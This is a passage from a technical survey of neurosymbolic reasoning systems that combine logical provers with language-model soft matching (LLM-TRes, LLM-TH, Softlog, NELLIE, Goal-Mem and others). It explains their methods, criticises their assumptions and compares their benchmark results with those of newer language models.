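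The value 0.392 can be read as the probability that both soft matches are right only if the model's probabilities are accurate and the two matches are independent. Even then, it is not the probability that the Garlic Shrimp suits the diner. When a proof uses the same match twice, the result is no longer the probability that all its matches are right, because LLM-TRes multiplies by that match's probability twice even though both uses depend on the same assumption. DeepSoftLog counts the probability of a repeated match only once.

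The scores are more useful for comparing options. LLM-TRes has no cut-off below which a match fails, so it can often "prove" every option, even absurd ones. In an example from Toroghi and colleagues, a crowd has intensified, and the system has to choose whether a father is likelier to hand his son some money or grab his son's hand as a result. It found a three-step proof of each, using the same clauses. The proofs differ only in the first match, where "keep an eye on son" is taken to entail handing over money in one proof and grabbing a hand in the other. The money proof scored 0.005 and the hand proof 0.883.

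For a yes-or-no question, LLM-TRes tries to prove both the statement and its negation and goes with the higher score.

### What a soft match assumes

A soft match has the same effect as using a bridging premise once. In the stew's proof, a soft match with the fact `catfish(stew)` reduced `not seafood(stew) or not kick(stew)` to `not kick(stew)` in one step. The bridging premise "whatever is catfish is seafood" can be written as the clause `seafood(X) or not catfish(X)`. With that clause in the knowledge base, ordinary resolution reaches the same result in two steps.

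1. Cancelling `seafood` against the bridging premise leaves `not catfish(stew) or not kick(stew)`.
2. Cancelling `catfish` against the fact leaves `not kick(stew)`.

The same expansion works for any pair of clauses. Suppose one clause is `A or B`, the other is `C or not D`, and B entails D according to the model. The soft match cancels B against `not D` and produces `A or C`. The bridging premise is `D or not B`. Resolving it with the first clause gives `A or D`, and resolving that with the second gives `A or C`. Stickel's soundness proof for the total form also replaces each theory step with ordinary steps.

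So we can rewrite every finished proof as an ordinary resolution proof with one extra premise for each soft match. The conclusion follows from the knowledge base and those premises.

The proof needs slightly less than the full premises, because they only have to hold for this stew. It is enough that this stew is seafood if it is catfish, or that it has a kick if it is Cajun. Some Cajun dishes are mild, so "whatever is Cajun has a kick" is false as a general rule, but the step may still be correct here. The model can't determine whether it is, because it compares only the phrases and has no other information about the dish.

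One proof in the LLM-TRes paper shows how bad a bridging premise can be. The question was whether a number x is imaginary, given that x is a Mersenne prime (a prime one less than a power of two) and a list of rules about numbers. Two of the rules, both simplified from real mathematics, are that complex numbers are imaginary and that real numbers are not. LLM-TRes found a seven-step proof that x is imaginary, with a score of 0.923. Six steps are exact. The other cancels `not complex(x)` against `not imaginary(x)`, using the bridging premise "whatever is not imaginary is complex". Combined with the rule that complex numbers are imaginary, this premise implies that everything is imaginary.

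The system still gave the right answer, because it also found an exact proof that x is not imaginary, with a score of 1. With the false premise added, however, the premises contradict each other, and ordinary logic would let a prover derive anything from them. LLM-TRes avoids this only by ranking one proof above the other. Without the exact proof, a score of 0.923 would have looked like strong support for the wrong answer.

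A theory in Stickel's sense is a fixed set of rules that someone can check for consistency, but a language model's judgements may contradict one another. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) responds to this problem by moving the model into a logic's interpretation function, which assigns truth values to basic statements. The logic is paraconsistent, meaning that a contradiction does not make every statement provable. Conflicting answers therefore do less damage, but a wrong answer still affects whatever depends on it.

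### Several arguments, types and hyperresolution

LLM-TRes handles only predicates with one argument, so every phrase in a problem has to describe the same object, x. This leads to some odd logic. In the proof about the father and his son, x is the father, so the proof, taken literally, means that the father is an intensified crowd.

*LLM-based Typed Hyperresolution for Commonsense Reasoning with Knowledge Bases* (Toroghi, Pesaranghader and colleagues, 2025) removes that restriction. Its system, LLM-TH, allows predicates with any number of arguments, such as `can_drive_between(X, Y)`. One of its test knowledge bases is also much larger, with more than 32,000 rules on subjects from food to vehicles.

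In one of its proofs, the question is whether the drug sulfadiazine resolves an infection caused by Rhodospirillaceae, a family of bacteria. The knowledge base has rules leading from "can be used to treat" to "can be used to kill" and from there to "disinfects", but no rule about resolving infections. LLM-TH lets "disinfects" stand in for "resolves infection caused by", with a probability of 0.981. The other four steps are exact, so 0.981 is also the score for the whole proof. Toroghi and colleagues write the missing rule out in full next to the step, which makes the bridging premise easy to see:

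`resolves_infection(A, B) if disinfects(A, B)`, where A is a bacterium and B is an antibiotic

"Bacterium" and "antibiotic" are types, labels that restrict what a variable may stand for. They make the premise more plausible here, because it is false without them: bleach also disinfects, but it doesn't cure infections.

The main purpose of types, though, is to narrow the search. A predicate such as "contains" can appear in rules about recipes and in rules about animals, and without types the prover would try them all. Logically, a type is another condition, so the typed rule above means the same as an untyped rule with two extra conditions, `bacterium(A)` and `antibiotic(B)`. When LLM-TH cancels two statements, any variable they share has to satisfy the conditions from both, so its resulting type is the overlap of the two types.

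The entailment model estimates whether the types fit. If the two statements have n arguments, with types t₁, …, tₙ on one side and t′₁, …, t′ₙ on the other, then

type score = (1/n) × Σᵢ max{p(tᵢ entails t′ᵢ), p(t′ᵢ entails tᵢ)}

For each pair of argument types, the formula takes the larger of the probabilities for the two directions, because either type may be the more general one. It then averages over the arguments. Suppose a goal about a recipe and an ingredient is matched against a rule about a dish and a food. If the larger probabilities (again invented) are 0.90 and 0.96, the type score is 0.93. If the rule is instead about a habitat and an animal, and the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.10, the type score is 0.06.

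This formula is only a rough stand-in for the overlap that the logic calls for, in three ways.

- An average lets a good argument make up for an impossible one. Two arguments that score 1 and 0 average 0.5, although no valid match exists.
- Two types can overlap without either entailing the other. Some pets are reptiles, but "pet" does not entail "reptile" or the reverse, so a legitimate match gets a low score.
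- Taking the larger direction is harmless for a variable, which can simply take the narrower type. It is not harmless for a particular thing. If the knowledge base lists an iguana as an animal, a rule about mammals gets a high type score, because "mammal" entails "animal". Using the rule assumes that the iguana is a mammal, and the published algorithm has no step that proves it.

The third case adds an assumption to the proof. A conclusion from LLM-TH depends on the knowledge base, the bridging premises between predicates, and an assumption about types wherever a rule is narrower than the thing it is applied to.

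LLM-TH also selects its candidates differently. Instead of using the embedding shortlist, it considers every clause containing a statement with the same number of arguments as one in the active clause, where exactly one of the two statements is negated. The match between `not complex(x)` and `not imaginary(x)` would fail this test because both are negated. Toroghi and colleagues note that one can lift the restriction to allow for phrases that contain a negation, such as "not spicy".

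Arguments match by position, the first with the first and the second with the second. This is risky for predicates that list the same things in a different order. `parent_of(ann, bob)` means that Ann is the parent, while `child_of(ann, bob)` means that Bob is. Types don't rule out the match, because Ann and Bob are both people. Only the entailment model's low score for the step from "parent of" to "child of" prevents it.

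Hyperresolution, the last addition, combines several cancellations in one step. In another of the printed proofs, the question is whether one can take a road trip between Biyabanak, in Iran, and Ryam Frolovskiy, in Russia. After some steps the prover holds this clause:

`not share_border(iran, B) or not share_border(B, russia)`

An ordinary prover would pick one of Iran's neighbours for B, check whether it borders Russia, and backtrack if it doesn't. Hyperresolution looks for a value of B that satisfies both conditions at once and finds Azerbaijan. Toroghi and colleagues use pyDatalog for this, a tool that treats the facts like a database.

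However, the general formula printed for hyperresolution is not valid, because it cancels several pairs of statements between two clauses at once. For example, "the dish is beef or fish" and "the dish is not beef or not fish" are both true of the catfish stew, but cancelling both pairs leaves nothing, which would count as a contradiction. The valid form cancels each negated statement against a separate clause. The printed proofs do this, using one fact for each condition, so a programmer should follow them rather than the formula.

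The matcher can be replaced, as in Braid. In some experiments, Toroghi and colleagues removed several consecutive rules from the knowledge base, so that a single match had to span a wider gap, such as from "played in" a country to "submitted tax forms in" it. Making that match requires reasoning about professional players, their income and the taxes they owe. For these cases they also tried Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model that doesn't directly give an entailment probability, and tested two ways to get a score from it. The first computed the probability the model assigns to the sentence "predicate 1 entails predicate 2". The second had the model reason in writing and then state a number between 0 and 1, which worked much better for wide gaps.

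### Which score comes first?

LLM-TH ranks the clauses in its queue by the product of each clause's type scores. It breaks ties by the product of the predicate scores (the entailment probabilities between phrases), then by clause length.

Taken literally, this order would make the predicate scores almost irrelevant, because type scores are averages of probabilities and two of them will rarely be exactly equal. A clause with a type score of 0.93 and a predicate score of 0.10 would beat one with 0.92 and 0.99, even though the first clause's predicate match is almost certainly wrong according to the model. The order would also penalize long proofs. Seven steps with a type score of 0.99 each give a product of 0.93, which loses to a single step at 0.95, regardless of what the phrases mean.

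The printed proofs suggest that the system does not behave like this.

| Question | Rule missing? | Type score | Predicate score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does sulfadiazine disinfect Rhodospirillaceae? | no | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Can one drive between Biyabanak and Ryam Frolovskiy? | no | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Does sulfadiazine resolve an infection caused by Rhodospirillaceae? | yes | 1 | 0.981 | 5 |
| Can one take a road trip between Ryam Frolovskiy and Biyabanak? | yes | 1 | 0.994 | 6 |

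The type score is 1 in every case. For the drug questions, that may be because the rules mostly share the same types. The road questions are more informative because some of their rules apply to countries and others to locations. A raw probability that "country" entails "location" would normally fall a little short of 1, so the system either rounds high type scores up or gives any sufficiently good fit a score of 1. Toroghi and colleagues describe the type score as a "hard filter" against invalid types, which suggests the second. If every acceptable clause gets a type score of 1, clauses will normally tie on type, and the predicate scores decide between them.

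The published formula includes no such rounding or cut-off, so anyone who rebuilds LLM-TH from it has to add one and choose where to set it. If the cut-off is too low, rules about animals get into proofs about recipes. If it is too high, the prover discards a sound rule because it uses "dish" where the goal has "recipe", which is the kind of mismatch soft matching was meant to overcome.

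## How does matching work when the facts are plain sentences?

LLM-TRes and LLM-TH compare phrases, so a person or another model first has to turn the text into clauses with predicates and arguments. Softlog, NELLIE and Goal-Mem skip most of that work and keep the knowledge base as ordinary sentences. Softlog accepts a stored sentence if it is close to the goal, and NELLIE accepts one that entails the goal. Goal-Mem also checks the values that a match assigns to variables.

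### Softlog: a nearby sentence counts as a match

Tarau (2024), in *Through the Looking Glass, and what Horn Clause Programs Found There*, suggested storing the embeddings of sentences written by a language model and letting a prover adopt the nearby ones as assumptions. A year later, in *On LLM-generated Logic Programs and their Inference Execution Methods*, he implemented the idea as Softlog, an extension of the small Prolog-like language Natlog. The programmer marks certain goals for soft matching, and Softlog handles each in three steps.

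1. Compute the embedding of the goal and find the k stored sentences nearest to it.
2. Drop any sentence whose distance from the goal exceeds a threshold.
3. Assign each remaining sentence in turn to the goal's variable and return it as an answer.

The example program searches a short list of quotations for the three nearest to the query (k = 3) and keeps those within a distance of 0.70. The query is "What happens if you do not know where you go". No stored sentence is identical to it, so exact unification would fail. Softlog returns Yogi Berra's remark that "you will end up somewhere else", at a distance of 0.587, and Lewis Carroll's that "any road will get you there", at 0.672. The third neighbour must have been more than 0.70 away. With a threshold of 0.60, only Berra's remark would have matched.

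For every match, Softlog records the stored sentence as a fact, along with a rule that the query holds if that sentence does. Tarau calls the fact and the rule abduced clauses, after abduction, which means adopting an assumption because it would complete an argument. Adding them to the program produces an ordinary logic program that gives the same answers by exact matching.

The log is therefore a list of unusual bridging premises. A question is neither true nor false, so nobody can judge whether the clause "this question holds if Berra's remark does" is correct. The clause records only that the two sentences were close.

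For another query, about what Alice said on following advice, Softlog returns "I give myself very good advice but I very seldom follow it", which the list attributes to Lewis Carroll. The match rests on an association between the two names, which most readers would accept because Alice is Carroll's character. But a program that used the result to identify the speaker would get Carroll instead of Alice. It would also have to extract the name by other means, because Softlog's variable takes the whole sentence as its value. Softlog is a proof of concept, and the evidence for it consists of a few queries like these.

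### NELLIE: a sentence has to entail the goal

Weir and colleagues' system, NELLIE, uses entailment for matching, whereas Softlog uses distance. NELLIE answers multiple-choice science questions from WorldTree, a corpus of about 9,000 sentences such as "a bird is an animal". It rewrites each answer option as a statement and tries to prove each one. The prover is a Prolog program whose symbols are whole sentences, and it has three ways to prove a statement.

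1. Find a sentence in the corpus that entails the statement.
2. Have a language model write two simpler statements. If an entailment model judges that the two together entail the original, prove each of them.
3. Take a corpus sentence as the first of the two simpler statements, have the language model write only the second, and prove that one.

The first way to match sentences is soft unification. Embeddings supply a shortlist of 15 corpus sentences, and entailment models reject those that don't entail the statement. The match score is an entailment model's confidence, the proof score is the lowest score in the proof, and the option with the highest-scoring proof is chosen. In the other two ways, a language model writes rules during the proof, as in Braid.

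Judging two premises together removes a limit of LLM-TRes. A model given both "the platter contains beef" and "the platter contains seafood" can accept that the platter is surf and turf.

In one of NELLIE's proofs, the statement is that particles move more rapidly as a block of iron melts. The language model splits it into "a block of iron is a kind of object" and a general claim that melting speeds up an object's particles. It then splits the general claim into two more statements:

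- Melting means turning from solid to liquid by gaining heat energy. The corpus contains an almost identical sentence.
- The particles in an object move faster when the object gains heat. The closest support in the corpus is a sentence about temperature, which states that the molecules of a substance move faster as it gets hotter.

The second match needs the bridging premise that adding heat raises the temperature. This is usually true, but not while a solid is melting, when the heat goes into the change of state. Weir and colleagues present the proof as a good one, and it reads well. Readers will notice the gap only if they compare the last two sentences and know some physics.

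Most of NELLIE's work is search. A statement can be split in many valid ways, but few lead to sentences in the corpus. NELLIE therefore generates about 120 candidate pairs at each step. It writes a third of them freely, a third to fit templates from the corpus, such as "... is a kind of ...", and a third starting from a retrieved sentence. Accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points without the retrieved sentences and by 1 to 1.5 points without the templates.

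The main comparison was with Entailer, which builds similar proofs but stops when its own model assigns high confidence to a statement, even if no source supports it. The questions came from EntailmentBank, a dataset of science questions with worked proofs, and from WorldTree's question set. The models are small and old, so the differences between their scores matter more than the absolute scores.

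| System | EntailmentBank (% correct) | WorldTree (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| NELLIE, 3 billion parameters | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Entailer, 3 billion | 48.7 | 45.2 |
| Entailer, 3 billion, one split only | 64.9 | 47.7 |
| Entailer, 11 billion | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| Entailer, 11 billion, one split only | 71.1 | 74.1 |

NELLIE came close to the accuracy of a much larger system, even though it had to end every proof in facts from the corpus. Part of its accuracy depends on a separate model with 11 billion parameters, which turns the answer options into statements before the proof begins. When Weir and colleagues tried a substitute for this model, accuracy fell by more than ten points, partly because the substitute tended to turn wrong options into true statements.

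An off-the-shelf entailment model accepted too many false matches to be useful, so Weir and colleagues trained one on science sentences. They found the entailment threshold to be one of the most important settings, because a low threshold let in many bad proofs and a high one left no proofs.

Of 50 inspected NELLIE proofs of correct answers, 39 were judged fully acceptable. Most of the other 11 had a step with incomplete premises. Among 136 wrong answers, the most common cause was that NELLIE found no proof of the right option.

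A knowledge base made of text is easy to extend. Questions in another dataset, OpenBookQA, need everyday facts that WorldTree lacks, such as that a suit of armour is made of metal. Adding a file of such sentences raised accuracy by 11 to 12 points without new rules or retraining.

NELLIE's two main drawbacks, according to *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024), are that it needs a clean corpus and that its components need training data from the same subject. The paper introduces a successor, TreeWise, which uses general models such as GPT-4 and can search Wikipedia. *From Models to Microtheories* (2024) calls systems of this kind entailment engines, and defines a statement as grounded in a corpus if a proof shows how it follows from sentences there. Grounding in this sense is only as reliable as the proof's steps, which are judged by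 a model that has usually learned to do so from examples.

### Why sentences need variables

NELLIE's statements contain no variables. A multiple-choice question supplies the candidate answers, so NELLIE only has to evaluate complete statements. For an open question, such as which drink someone ordered, a prover has to find the missing value.

Variables also keep track of which object is which. A faulty proof from NELLIE derived that temperature decreases when heat is applied. It relied on a corpus sentence about an object that heat flows out of, which does get colder, but the proof confused that object with one receiving heat. In a logical rule, X would stand for the object in both places, so the prover could not make this swap.

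### Goal-Mem: the values have to be right too

Goal-Mem reintroduces variables. It answers questions from a conversational agent's memory, a store of past conversations too long for the model to reread before every reply. Such agents usually retrieve the memories that most resemble the user's latest message. Liang, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goal-Oriented Reasoning for RAG-based Memory in Conversational Agentic LLM Systems* that the necessary facts may not resemble the message at all.

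In their example, Alice liked the cafe she visited last week and asks which drink to try this time. Goal-Mem has a language model turn the request into a goal and write a rule for it, with three conditions, or subgoals:

- Alice likes (y: flavour).
- (x: drink) contains (y: flavour).
- (x: drink) is served in (z: cafe visited last week).

If all three hold, the agent recommends x. The relations and types are ordinary English, but x, y and z are logical variables. Goal-Mem searches the memory separately for each subgoal and tries to unify what it finds.

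Suppose the first subgoal has already matched a memory that Alice likes matcha, so y = Matcha. For the second subgoal, the search finds a memory that the cafe advertised a Kyoto Latte with matcha powder. The language model proposes x = Kyoto Latte and y = Matcha Powder, and this substitution has to pass three checks.

**Type consistency.** Each value has to fit the type of its variable. A Kyoto Latte is a drink, so x passes. The memory labels matcha powder as an ingredient, so the model has to judge whether "ingredient" entails "flavour". Liang and colleagues accept that it does, although this is literally false, since ice is an ingredient but not a flavour. The match only requires matcha powder to be a flavour. Their prompt is more sensible than the formula here, because it also accepts a value that is itself an instance of the type.

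The check runs in the right direction, from the value's type to the variable's type. It would therefore reject the match that lets LLM-TH apply a rule about mammals to an iguana listed only as an animal.

A new match must agree with earlier substitutions. For example, the variable y may already have the value Matcha when a new match proposes Matcha Powder. Robinson's algorithm treats these as two different constants, so unification would fail. Goal-Mem uses the language model to judge whether they are the same thing in this context, and accepts the match. It would reject Strawberry. Without this check, the agent could learn that Alice likes matcha, find a drink with strawberry, and treat both subgoals as proved.

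With the values filled in, the subgoal becomes "Kyoto Latte contains Matcha Powder". The model judges that the memory entails this.

The third subgoal fails at first. A memory records that the Momoco cafe advertised the Kyoto Latte, but nothing yet shows that Momoco is the cafe Alice visited last week. Goal-Mem then writes a new subgoal, "Alice visited (z: cafe) last week", and searches the memory again. If it finds that the cafe was Momoco, every variable has a value, and the agent recommends the Kyoto Latte. The new subgoal makes the system prove the factual claim contained in the type "cafe visited last week", a step that LLM-TH lacks.

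If refining a subgoal doesn't help, Goal-Mem tries a different rule for the original goal. In the experiments, it could try up to three rules and refine each up to five times. The language model judges all the open subgoals against all the retrieved memories in a single call, so that the order of the facts doesn't determine which value is chosen. The verdict is yes or no, without a match score. If a required value is missing or the facts conflict, the model has to answer "I don't know".

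NELLIE tests whether its two simpler statements entail the original, but the published Goal-Mem algorithm does not test whether a rule's subgoals are sufficient. With the rule in the example, Goal-Mem would recommend the Kyoto Latte even if Alice, who asked what to try this time, had ordered one last week.

### Goal-Mem's results

Liang and colleagues added Goal-Mem to eight existing memory systems. Two search raw conversations by embedding or by keyword, and the others organise memories into extracted facts, trees or graphs. The questions came from LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two question sets about long conversations, and a language model graded the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with Goal-Mem, using Gemma 4 26B or GPT-5.4 mini as the language model.

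| Memory system | LoCoMo, Gemma | LoCoMo, GPT | LongMemEval, Gemma | LongMemEval, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 62.4 → 79.4 | 63.1 → 76.1 | 53.3 → 63.0 | 58.9 → 61.7 |
| Keyword search | 60.5 → 77.7 | 66.9 → 74.6 | 55.3 → 64.0 | 54.4 → 57.8 |
| Mem0 | 61.9 → 68.2 | 63.4 → 66.0 | 49.7 → 58.7 | 54.2 → 59.2 |
| Mem0-Graph | 59.5 → 63.4 | 61.9 → 62.9 | 44.7 → 51.0 | 48.3 → 52.2 |
| MemTree | 42.4 → 54.6 | 44.6 → 60.5 | 56.0 → 66.3 | 51.7 → 55.8 |
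| RAPTOR | 51.1 → 65.3 | 55.9 → 63.2 | 51.1 → 65.7 | 50.0 → 56.7 |
| A-MEM | 44.4 → 59.1 | 41.8 → 65.1 | 56.3 → 64.0 | 52.5 → 59.2 |
| GraphRAG | 55.5 → 65.8 | 57.9 → 64.5 | 53.0 → 61.7 | 46.3 → 50.8 |

Accuracy rose with Goal-Mem in all 32 comparisons. Most of the LoCoMo gains are well outside the margins of error. In the last column, the margins are four to eight points and the ranges with and without Goal-Mem overlap for every memory system, so the only substantial evidence of improvement there is the consistent direction of the results. Mem0 and Mem0-Graph gained little on LoCoMo. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the systems' condensed memories, which lose details such as dates before the search begins. On LoCoMo questions that require several facts, the gains with Gemma ranged from 8 to 28 points.

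Liang and colleagues ran a harder test by comparing Goal-Mem with four methods that also search repeatedly but work forwards from the question and whatever they have found so far. With Gemma, Goal-Mem beat the best of the four in 15 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-5.4 mini, it did so in only 9 of 16, and in 3 of 8 on LongMemEval.

The checks helped Goal-Mem answer some individual questions correctly. One question asked for the state in which James adopted a puppy. The four forward methods all answered "Stamford", the city in the memory. Goal-Mem answered "Connecticut" because its variable had the type "state". But the step from Stamford to Connecticut came from the model's own knowledge, and there are other Stamfords. An answer that Goal-Mem counts as supported by memory can still depend on a bridging premise that the memory doesn't contain.

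In the ablations, allowing Goal-Mem up to three refinements helped, especially with the weaker memory systems, while allowing more than one rule added little. Most questions needed no refinement. Liang and colleagues did not remove the three checks one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from careful matching and how much from searching for each subgoal separately. With keyword search, Goal-Mem took about 15 seconds and used about 17,000 tokens (word fragments processed by the model) per question. The forward methods that reread retrieved memories took about as long and used between 12,000 and 23,000 tokens.

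### Closeness, entailment and bindings

An invented example shows how the three kinds of matching differ. The goal is "(x: dish) is spicy", and an earlier match has set x to the catfish stew.

| Stored sentence | Close to the goal? | Entails that some dish is spicy? | Entails it for the catfish stew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catfish stew is not spicy. | probably | no | no |
| The shrimp curry is very spicy. | probably | yes | no |
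| The catfish stew is fiery. | probably | yes | yes |

Softlog could accept all three sentences, because they share a topic and most of their words. An entailment model should reject the first. NELLIE would normally reject the second as well, but only because its statement would already name the stew. Goal-Mem can leave the dish unspecified at the start and still reject the curry later.

Goal-Mem's stricter test is harder for the model, which must correctly judge types, whether two names refer to the same thing, and entailment for a single match. The test also produces no scores for ranking proofs. When LLM-TRes or NELLIE finds proofs of two rival answers, it can select the answer with the stronger proof, but Goal-Mem accepts both and has no score to choose between them.

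The Neural Unifier, from *Neural Unification for Logic Reasoning over Natural Language*, uses two BERT models to do all of the unification. The first learned to check whether a simple query matches the given facts. The second learned to convert a harder query into a vector from which the first can get the right answer. For example, given a rule that rough people are green, the second model should convert "Bob is green" into a vector equivalent to "Bob is rough". After training on two-step queries, the pair answered 98.4% of provable five-step queries correctly, compared with 74.4% for a single model trained on queries of up to two steps. The pair did badly on queries that had no proof. Its accuracy was 34.4% on queries that needed no rules, 69% of which had no proof. Because the converted query is a vector, the method also produces no intermediate statements that a person could read.

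*Safin-1.5* (2026) gives the language model much less to do. The system translates the sentences into logic and keeps a table of what each symbol meant in the original text. A symbolic solver searches for a proof and identifies the entailments the proof is missing, and the language model judges only whether each one is reasonable.

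## How much does the approach gain, and do stronger models remove the need for it?

Toroghi and colleagues tested LLM-TRes, and later LLM-TH, against language models that answered the same questions by reasoning in prose. Both systems usually gave more correct answers, and their proofs did better when people checked them. However, the comparison models date from 2023 and 2024, and some of the best scores came from questions that needed no soft matching. Models from 2025 and 2026 solve short deduction problems almost perfectly without help, though they still fail on long ones.

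### LLM-TRes against the chatbots of its time

Toroghi and colleagues gave LLM-TRes three sets of questions.

- Recipe-MPR contains 500 recipe requests like the diner's, each with five options. It has no written rules, so the proofs depend almost entirely on soft matches.
- ProntoQA asks true-or-false questions about categories, such as whether a Mersenne prime is imaginary. The test used 500 questions with five-step proofs, and the knowledge base held every rule they needed.
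- COPA-SSE describes an event and two possible effects, with short explanations that serve as rules. The example of the father in the crowd comes from this set.

Four of the baselines were chatbots prompted to reason step by step before answering, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Another, LAMBADA, has a language model do the backward chaining itself, choosing the rules and checking the facts. The last was LLM-TRes's own entailment model, used alone to score directly how well the facts supported each answer.

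| Method | Recipe-MPR (% correct) | ProntoQA (% correct) | COPA-SSE (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-TRes | 82.2 | 99.0 | 88.8 |
| Entailment model alone | 68.2 | 74.0 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.4 | 73.8 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8 | 71.8 | 83.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.9 | 90.2 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 46.0 | 58.8 | 81.8 |
| LAMBADA | – | 58.0 | – |

LLM-TRes came second on Recipe-MPR, the best test of soft matching, with 11 fewer correct answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo. That difference is within the margin of error for 500 questions. The result is good for a matcher with 406 million parameters, but LLM-TRes also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to translate sentences into clauses.

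The 99.0% on ProntoQA reflects ordinary resolution, because with every rule present the prover rarely needs the entailment model.

The full system gained 14 points over the entailment model alone on recipes, 25 on ProntoQA and 6 on COPA-SSE. Part of this gain comes from the translator, which had already split each request into separate conditions. Asking about "seafood" and "a kick" one at a time is easier than asking about both at once.

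Toroghi and colleagues also checked by hand the proofs behind each method's first 20 right answers. All 20 LLM-TRes proofs were fully correct on recipes and on ProntoQA, and 18 were on COPA-SSE. The best rival on each set had 17, 16 and 17, respectively. The samples are so small that a system whose proofs are right only 83% of the time could still produce 20 good ones in a row by luck. The check also left out wrong answers, so it can't show how convincing a proof of a false conclusion looks.

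### Removing rules at random

A second experiment made ProntoQA harder by deleting zero to six randomly chosen rules from each knowledge base, so that some proofs needed a soft match.

The accuracy of both LLM-TRes and Mistral 7B, the strongest chatbot on this set, fell as more rules were removed. LLM-TRes was more accurate at most levels of removal, and its lead in proof quality was more consistent.

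The number of deleted rules overstates how much missing knowledge the matcher had to make up for. In the Mersenne prime problem, only five of the ten rules belong to the proof. Deleting one rule at random leaves the proof intact 50% of the time, and deleting two leaves it intact 22% of the time. A needed rule is certain to be missing only when six or more are deleted. The early part of the curve therefore mixes questions that needed a soft match with questions that exact resolution could still answer.

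In a third experiment, Toroghi and colleagues deleted two rules and added up to 75 from other questions as distractions. LLM-TRes and Mistral both kept their accuracy. But a knowledge base of this size fits easily into a chatbot's prompt, so the test is little evidence of how either would perform with a large one.

### LLM-TH and the missing rule

For LLM-TH, Toroghi and colleagues built two much larger knowledge bases by combining facts from Wikidata, a public database, with general rules they wrote themselves. The first has more than 32,000 entries about living things, food, vehicles, medicine and sport, and comes with 1,000 questions. The second has more than 12,000 entries about geography and comes with 500 questions. Most baseline models were larger than before, including Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Since neither knowledge base would fit in the baselines' prompts, a retriever selected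 the entries that looked most relevant to each question.

The main test removed one rule from each question's proof. For example, the knowledge base might record that someone earned revenue in a country but no longer contain the rule linking this to submitting tax forms there. The table gives the LLM-TH score and the best baseline score under each condition.

| Condition | General knowledge (% correct) | Geography (% correct) |
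|---|---|---|
| LLM-TH, all rules present | 100 | 100 |
| Best baseline with retrieval, all rules present | 86 | 91 |
| LLM-TH, one rule missing | 97 | 95 |
| Best baseline with retrieval, one rule missing | 77 | 68 |
| Best baseline with perfect retrieval, one rule missing | 94 | 89 |
| Best baseline with no knowledge base | 80 | 87 |

The perfect scores in the first row again come from ordinary resolution. They show that the search can handle tens of thousands of entries, partly because types cut the number of reasoning steps almost in half. Prover9, a theorem prover designed for mathematics, crashed on the larger knowledge base. It solved 5% of the geography questions in the time LLM-TH took, even with a perfect translation. Prover9 is poorly suited to a collection made up mostly of facts about individual things, so its results don't show that exact provers in general would do badly.

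With one rule missing, LLM-TH led the baselines by 20 points on general knowledge and 27 on geography. Much of that lead arose because the baselines' retriever missed entries they needed. When Toroghi and colleagues gave the baselines every remaining entry from the proof, the gaps shrank to 3 and 6 points. LLM-TH doesn't depend on a retriever because it considers every clause of the right form.

The retrieval baselines do poorly in the last row. On geography, Llama 3 70B scored 87% with no knowledge base, 91% when it retrieved from the complete one, and 66% when a rule was missing. The prompt asked for a proof from the knowledge base, so the model may have answered "False" when it couldn't find one. Toroghi and colleagues left the models without a knowledge base out of this comparison because removing a rule doesn't affect them. Including them cuts LLM-TH's lead to 17 points on general knowledge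 and 8 on geography.

Longer proofs were not consistently harder. The difficulty depended mainly on how hard the phrases were to match. Most methods, including LLM-TH, did worse on general-knowledge questions with three steps than on those with four. A three-step question about food required matching "consumed by people in" to "sold by businesses in". A four-step question about medicines required matching "is prescribed for same condition" to "can be used interchangeably", which was easier for the models.

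LLM-TH's advantage also depends on how many consecutive rules are missing. When two or three were missing from the general-knowledge proofs, its accuracy with the small entailment models fell sharply, while the retrieval baselines' accuracy fell less. Replacing the entailment model with Llama 3.1 8B, which reasoned in writing before giving a score, restored LLM-TH's lead. Small entailment models are good at one-step generalisations, which is what removing a single rule tests.

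On Recipes, which had no knowledge base to remove rules from, LLM-TH scored 84%. Llama 3 70B scored 91% after seeing a few worked examples, and VERA, which only estimates how plausible a statement is and produces no proof, scored 86%. LLM-TH's reasoning was better than Llama's, with fully correct explanations for 18 of 20 sampled right answers, compared with 14 of 20 for Llama.

### Newer models solve the short problems alone

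A sceptic could object that these baselines are old and that a 2026 model might not need a symbolic partner. Results on ProntoQA lend this some support. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tested leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on ProntoQA problems of one to three steps, using a difficult variant with irrelevant statements and rules that contradict reality. By June 2025, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect. McGinness and Baumgartner attribute the progress first to chain-of-thought prompting that developers built into the models, and then to training models to think before they answer.

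Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models...*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model on five-step ProntoQA problems about fictional categories. All four scored 100% unaided. This set, on which LLM-TRes once beat the best chatbot by nine points, no longer distinguishes between strong systems.

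Wang and colleagues also had each model translate the problems into logic for an exact solver. Averaged over three benchmarks (ProntoQA, ProofWriter and a set of ordering puzzles), this changed accuracy by between −0.25 and +0.63 points, depending on the model. On the ordering puzzles, using the solver slightly lowered accuracy for all four models. Earlier systems of this kind had reported gains of 12 to 26 points on ProofWriter with GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Those systems often used repeated attempts or majority votes, whereas Wang and colleagues allowed one attempt, so the gains are not strictly comparable. Still, the unaided models now score between 96% and 99% on ProofWriter, which leaves almost no room for a solver to improve accuracy.

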